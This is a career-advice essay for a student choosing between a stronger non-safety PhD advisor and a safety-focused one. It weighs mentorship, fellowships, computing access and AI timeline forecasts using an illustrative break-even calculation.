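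They also describe a reading group in which one member studies a safety researcher's agenda in depth, then explains and defends it before everyone debates it. Criticism feels less personal because the agenda belongs to someone outside the group. In another format, members present their own half-baked ideas. The stakes should be low, since people are easily discouraged when the group rejects an idea they worked hard on.

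Fellowships such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), Astra and the Pivotal Research Fellowship provide a mentor more formally, and AI Safety Camp runs research projects for newcomers. Program dates and lengths can change between rounds, so a student should check whether the current round fits into a summer or requires a leave of absence. Wehner took part in Pivotal and AI Safety Camp during his studies and was later a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. MATS now lists him as a mentor on its page *Jan Wehner*.

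Commenters on the post by Gleave and colleagues disagreed about how much these programs can replace. One thought their popularity showed that many researchers would gladly give 30 minutes a week to train someone. Another replied that MATS mentors often meet people weekly but only for a limited time, while research taste probably takes years to develop. The short length matters less to a student who already has a strong advisor, because they mainly need help judging impact. A mentor who gets on well with a fellow may keep mentoring them after the program ends, though the commenters had no figures on how often this happens.

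The fellowship can also come before the PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is aimed especially at people who have recently finished a program that teaches technical skills for alignment work, such as MATS or ARENA. They would start a PhD with some idea of which problems matter and whom to ask, so they would lose less by choosing an advisor outside safety.

An internship at an AI company may also give a student access to more computing power. In a reply to a reader, Wehner called academia's shortage of computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. He regularly dropped ideas because he didn't think he had the computing power to test them.

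These remedies fit the order that Gleave and colleagues recommend, in which students work on other people's projects first and move to their own safety ideas after a year or two. Alongside those early projects, students read about safety and keep a list of ideas without worrying too much about quality. They then pursue the safety-relevant ideas from the list that both they and their advisor think are strong, and gradually build their own agenda.

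The first stage should go well with the reinforcement-learning professor. The later move depends on whether the professor agrees that a safety idea is strong, so the student should start sharing ideas from the list early.

### Careers that began outside safety

Some safety researchers started out this way. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, written as part of a project at the organisation Nonlinear, draws on conversations with eleven people in the field to describe how they entered it.

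Alex Turner was doing a PhD in artificial intelligence that was unrelated to safety when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2017. He studied a lot of mathematics on his own, got to know safety researchers and in 2018 won an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He then changed his research focus and his supervisor.

Ethan Perez went into machine learning because 80,000 Hours suggested it could be a way to do good. He became more interested in safety during his PhD at New York University, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*, a paper on having AI systems argue so that a human can judge their answers.

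Vael Gates began a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley in 2016 and met the safety community through CHAI. Gates did one technical safety project, but the thesis otherwise didn't focus on safety. They later worked at Stanford on projects combining AI safety and social science, but said people shouldn't consider them an AI safety researcher.

These careers show that a student can move into safety during or after a PhD on something else. Turner's also shows that the move may mean leaving the original advisor. But Turner and Perez became more committed to safety after starting their PhDs. A student who already cares about alignment and chooses an advisor outside the field faces a different risk, which is that their interest will fade.

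The post itself warns about survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the people who succeeded. Suppose 100 students start PhDs outside safety and plan to switch later. Whether 60 switch or only 6, someone who interviews six safety researchers from the group will hear six success stories. The students who stayed in reinforcement learning or left research won't be in the sample.

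## How to compare two offers

Before accepting an offer, an applicant can check most of the answers to the four questions Gleave and colleagues suggest asking about a supervisor.

| Question | What to read | What to ask the lab's students |
|---|---|---|
| How good a researcher? | Recent papers led by students, including the baselines and the number of seeds | When did a result last fail to hold up, and what did the professor do? |
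| How good a mentor? | The size of the lab and where former students work now | How often did you meet last month? Who read your last draft? |
| How interested in safety? | Safety papers, workshop talks, students' internships | How does the professor react to ideas from outside the lab's field? |
| How much freedom? | The funding terms: who pays, for how long and for what work | Who chose your current project? |

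Gleave and colleagues recommend visiting the lab to ask current students about the professor's mentoring, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking former students frank questions too. Former students may be more candid because they no longer need the professor's computing time. People who left without finishing are also worth finding. If a postdoc does the day-to-day supervision, the applicant should meet the postdoc and ask when their contract ends.

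To check whether a professor is interested in safety, applicants can start with the 80,000 Hours list of potential supervisors, which has 58 names sorted by area, including 11 under interpretability and 13 under truthful and honest AI. The list still places David Krueger at Cambridge, though he is now in Montreal, so each entry is worth checking. A more direct test is to send the professor a one-page safety proposal. A helpful reply, such as a question about how the student would measure the effect, is a good sign even if it isn't enthusiastic.

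Wehner advises finding out whether the supervisor has a fixed plan for the student and would reject most of the student's ideas. The funding source matters too. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* said that getting a grant-funded place in the UK depends almost entirely on the advisor's opinion, while centres for doctoral training, which admit students in groups, use other criteria. An applicant with a grant-funded offer should ask what work the grant requires and what happens when it ends. They should also ask the department whether students can change advisor and whether the funding would move with them.

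Some answers should rule an offer out, such as signs of dishonesty, a professor with no time for students, or a grant that ties the whole PhD to a topic outside safety. If neither offer is ruled out, the student is choosing between better training and an earlier start on safety.

### A worked example

That choice depends on how long research can still make a difference. The numbers below are made up to illustrate this, and one unit is the value of a year's work by an ordinary safety researcher.

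Let *D* be the length of the PhD in years and *T* the number of years, counted from its start, in which research can still help. Under the stronger advisor, the student's work is worth *a* units a year to safety during the PhD and *A* units a year afterwards. Under the safety-focused advisor, the values are *b* and *B*. If *T* is longer than *D*, the totals are *Da* + (*T* − *D*)*A* and *Db* + (*T* − *D*)*B*, so the stronger advisor is the better choice when

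(*T* − *D*)(*A* − *B*) > *D*(*b* − *a*).

The left side is what the better training adds after the PhD, and the right side is the safety work the student gives up during it.

In a five-year PhD with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6, *A* = 2 and *B* = 1.5, a student who chooses the stronger advisor gives up 0.4 units a year, or 2 units in all, and then gains 0.5 units a year afterward. Catching up takes four more years, so the stronger advisor is better only if *T* is above 9.

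A sympathetic advisor can bring the break-even point forward. If the student does almost no safety work for two years (0.1 units a year) and then as much as the other professor's student (0.6), *a* averages 0.4 and the break-even point falls to 7 years.

| Years in which research can help | Stronger advisor | Stronger advisor, with some safety work | Safety-focused advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
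| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 15 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

If *T* is below 5, the student never reaches the years in which better training pays off, and the safety-focused advisor is better.

The result is very sensitive to *A* − *B*, the number a student is least able to estimate. With *A* at 1.7 instead of 2, the break-even point moves from 9 years to 15. The studies of mentorship in other sciences give some reason to think that *A* is larger than *B*, but they can't show how much larger it is in alignment research. A three-year British PhD would break even sooner, at 5.4 years, if it taught as much as the five-year one, which it probably wouldn't.

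### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows *T*, and putting its average into the formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose research has an equal chance of mattering for 3 years or for 15. At the average of 9 years, the two offers look tied. But if *T* is 3, a student who chooses the stronger advisor loses only three years of safety work, and if *T* is 15, they get ten years of better research after the PhD. On average, choosing the stronger advisor gains 2.5 units after the PhD and loses 1.6 during it.

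The possible gain from choosing the stronger advisor keeps growing after the PhD ends, but the possible loss doesn't, so a wider spread in *T* around the same average tends to favour that advisor. If the chance that research stops mattering is the same every year, the two offers are equally good when that chance is about 15%, which gives an average *T* of only six or seven years. The figure rises to about 19% if the stronger advisor allows safety work from the third year.

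In early 2023, Lawsen warned against the related mistake of treating the median forecast as the date when advanced AI will arrive. His example came from Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts. The median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was July 2027. Yet the forecasters gave only a 7% chance to 2027 and a 41% chance to dates after January 2029, six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived.

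Lawsen left out that 9%, assumed that research is useless after AGI, and calculated that someone who delayed their career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled their impact. He added that such forecasts are too unreliable to take literally and that the real uncertainty is probably wider.

### The dispute over timelines

Much of the disagreement about PhDs comes from differences in people's *timelines*, their estimates of when AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Gleave and colleagues say becoming a research lead typically takes about five years, which is unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five. Someone who expects it in ten would still have about five years to contribute. Wehner advises people who want a PhD mainly for skills or credibility to consider direct work instead,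 especially if timelines might be short.

Lawsen and 80,000 Hours think personal fit usually matters more than timelines. The impact of jobs and people's chances of doing well in them both vary enormously, so choosing the right path can outweigh a delay of several years. They also object to treating a PhD as pure delay. Lawsen compares it to an entry-level research job and points out that in the second year of his PhD, Collin Burns published a paper that Lawsen thought clearly counted as research output.

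The point about fit also applies to a choice between two professors. If the student in the example would do work that is a third better under the safety-focused professor because the two get on well, *B* rises from 1.5 to 2. The stronger advisor then offers no advantage after the PhD, whatever the value of *T*. The point about delay applies less well, because the stronger advisor's offer does delay most of the safety work.

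A commenter on Lawsen's post replied that Lawsen had understated the urgency, because his calculation gave a year of work the same value whenever it happened before AGI. The commenter argued that an extra person made more difference early on because the field was growing quickly. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve much less than ten people working for ten. The commenter thought a year spent building up the field could be worth 10–20% more for each year earlier it came.

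If a year of research is worth 10% more for each year earlier it happens, the break-even point moves from 9 years to about 12. At 20%, the safety-focused advisor is better no matter how long research continues to matter, unless the stronger advisor allows some safety work. If that work starts in the third year, the stronger advisor is better when *T* is above about 13.

The same commenter argued that people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believe, because the community can do more good if AI comes soon. Someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might put 70% of their effort into the short case.

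Lawsen replied that he had left out several considerations that point the other way. Research done just before AGI can draw on a much better idea of what AGI will look like. Research leads may become more valuable as a field fills up with junior people who need direction. Work done after AGI probably has some value too. He also noted that a PhD removes a researcher's most junior years rather than delaying their whole career.

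Neither measured these effects, and they can't both be right about the overall direction. The choice between the two professors depends on which effects are larger. A student who thinks safety needs more people now has a good reason to choose the safety-focused advisor, even with fairly long timelines.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) strengthened the case for short timelines. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, saw Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

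*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

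The implications for *T* are less clear. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that runaway progress will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks there is little time left, but accepts that AI companies could stop or that governments could make them.

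Both very short and fairly long timelines remain possible. Someone who takes up an offer in autumn 2027 would finish a five-year PhD in 2032. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd said that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. A pessimistic assumption is that, if this happens, human research stops mattering at the end of 2028, about one year into the PhD, and that otherwise it matters for 15 years. Under that assumption, the stronger advisor still comes out ahead in the worked example, because choosing them adds 2 units on average after the PhD and loses about 1 during it.

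If research matters for only one more year, a first-year PhD student achieves little under either professor, so the choice depends almost entirely on the scenario in which research matters for longer. If that scenario lasts 9 years instead of 15, the safety-focused advisor is slightly better. Very short timelines are a stronger argument against starting a PhD than for choosing one professor over the other.

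### Career advice for a faster field

AI will also change what researchers do, and it may take over some skills sooner than others. That could move the break-even point, which would stay the same if AI made all of the student's work more productive by the same factor, under either professor and at every stage. As AI gets better at running experiments, an advisor's training in how to run them loses value, while the ability to choose a question and notice a misleading result may become more valuable. A strong advisor can teach much of that judgment, but a student also needs to learn which results would matter for safety, and the safety-focused advisor has more practice at judging this.

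In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk he gave at Stanford in June 2026, Anthropic researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein told young researchers to take AI progress seriously when they choose careers and research topics. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he said that AGI could arrive within three years, and that a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work. He advised choosing topics that benefit as computing power grows, and he included interpretability and safety among the fields worth entering. He uses AI every day for code and figures but warned against letting it write, because writing is a way of thinking.

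Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, is more encouraging. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), he expects that becoming an expert will take people about as long as it always has, and that society will want people who deeply understand what the machines are doing. If the frontier of knowledge moves during a PhD, the student can move with it, provided their advisor lets them. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, responds to a warning from an Anthropic researcher, probably Sohl-Dickstein, by arguing that society will highly value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it.

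Isola, Sohl-Dickstein and Todd all spoke before METR published its assessment. Isola's case for a PhD depends on people keeping an important role in research. Todd set out scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. A new graduate has more reason than a senior official to build skills that would be useful later, because the graduate has much less influence now.

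### Leaving early

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai argues that a student can leave a PhD if it goes badly or a better opportunity comes up. He cautions that leaving may upset the advisor and hurt the safety community, presumably by making professors warier of taking on students with the same interests. He also recommends telling the advisor early about any doubts about starting. A student who dislikes the institution but not the degree can often visit another lab or work from a safety hub.

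This makes the stronger advisor's offer less risky. In the worked example, a student who leaves for a safety job after two years has given up 0.8 units of safety work instead of 2. They also leave with two years of good training, though perhaps no safety papers to show an employer.

However, the student has to notice in time. Lawsen points out that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one, which favours starting. But if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch. And Wehner, who quit a PhD, says many students who should leave don't, partly because leaving feels like failing or letting people down.

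### Computing power

Computing power limits what a student can do under either professor. Bhalgat, who had spent four years as a PhD student at Oxford, writes in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* (2025) that training one large vision-language model costs more than most academic labs spend on research in a year. A problem that seems worth four years today may be solved, or made irrelevant, by a bigger model halfway through the PhD. He recommends topics that stay relevant, such as evaluation, safety and privacy.

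Academics also lack access to the inner workings of the most advanced closed models. In a reply to a reader, Wehner listed work that is still practical at a university: mechanistic interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Many academic labs can afford to run a frontier model or fine-tune it a little, but not to train one.

Much of this practical work is safety work, so the reinforcement-learning professor's student may find it easier to get enough computing power for a modest safety project than for a thesis on large-scale training. Applicants should still ask both professors how much computing power each student gets and whether the lab partners with a company. However, Lawsen argues that timelines are more likely to be short if today's best methods lead directly to AGI, and that those methods are the hardest to study at a university.

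### When a job is better than either offer

Gleave and colleagues generally favour PhDs for future research leads, but they think working as a machine-learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than doing a PhD in a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety. They believe the best option on one career path is usually far better than a typical option on another, and they advise exploring several paths at once. Lawsen considers it a mistake to start a PhD without first checking whether the intended career requires one.

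The same calculation works for a job. Suppose the student would produce 0.8 units a year there for the first five years and 1.5 a year afterwards. The job is then better than the safety-focused advisor's offer for any *T*, and the stronger advisor's offer is better than the job only if *T* is above 11. These numbers are for a job that teaches as much as the safety-focused professor does, and many jobs teach less. Gleave and colleagues warn that safety nonprofits often have fixed research agendas and junior staff who may not be good mentors, and that managers at industrial labs seldom let engineers explore their own ideas.

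Wehner is more optimistic about learning on the job. He notes that the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. But he accepts that a PhD can be the best choice for someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job, or who needs a visa. He also points out that a safety organisation could probably hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas a PhD place might otherwise go to someone who doesn't. That is a reason to take the stronger advisor's offer over a job, provided the student eventually works on safety.
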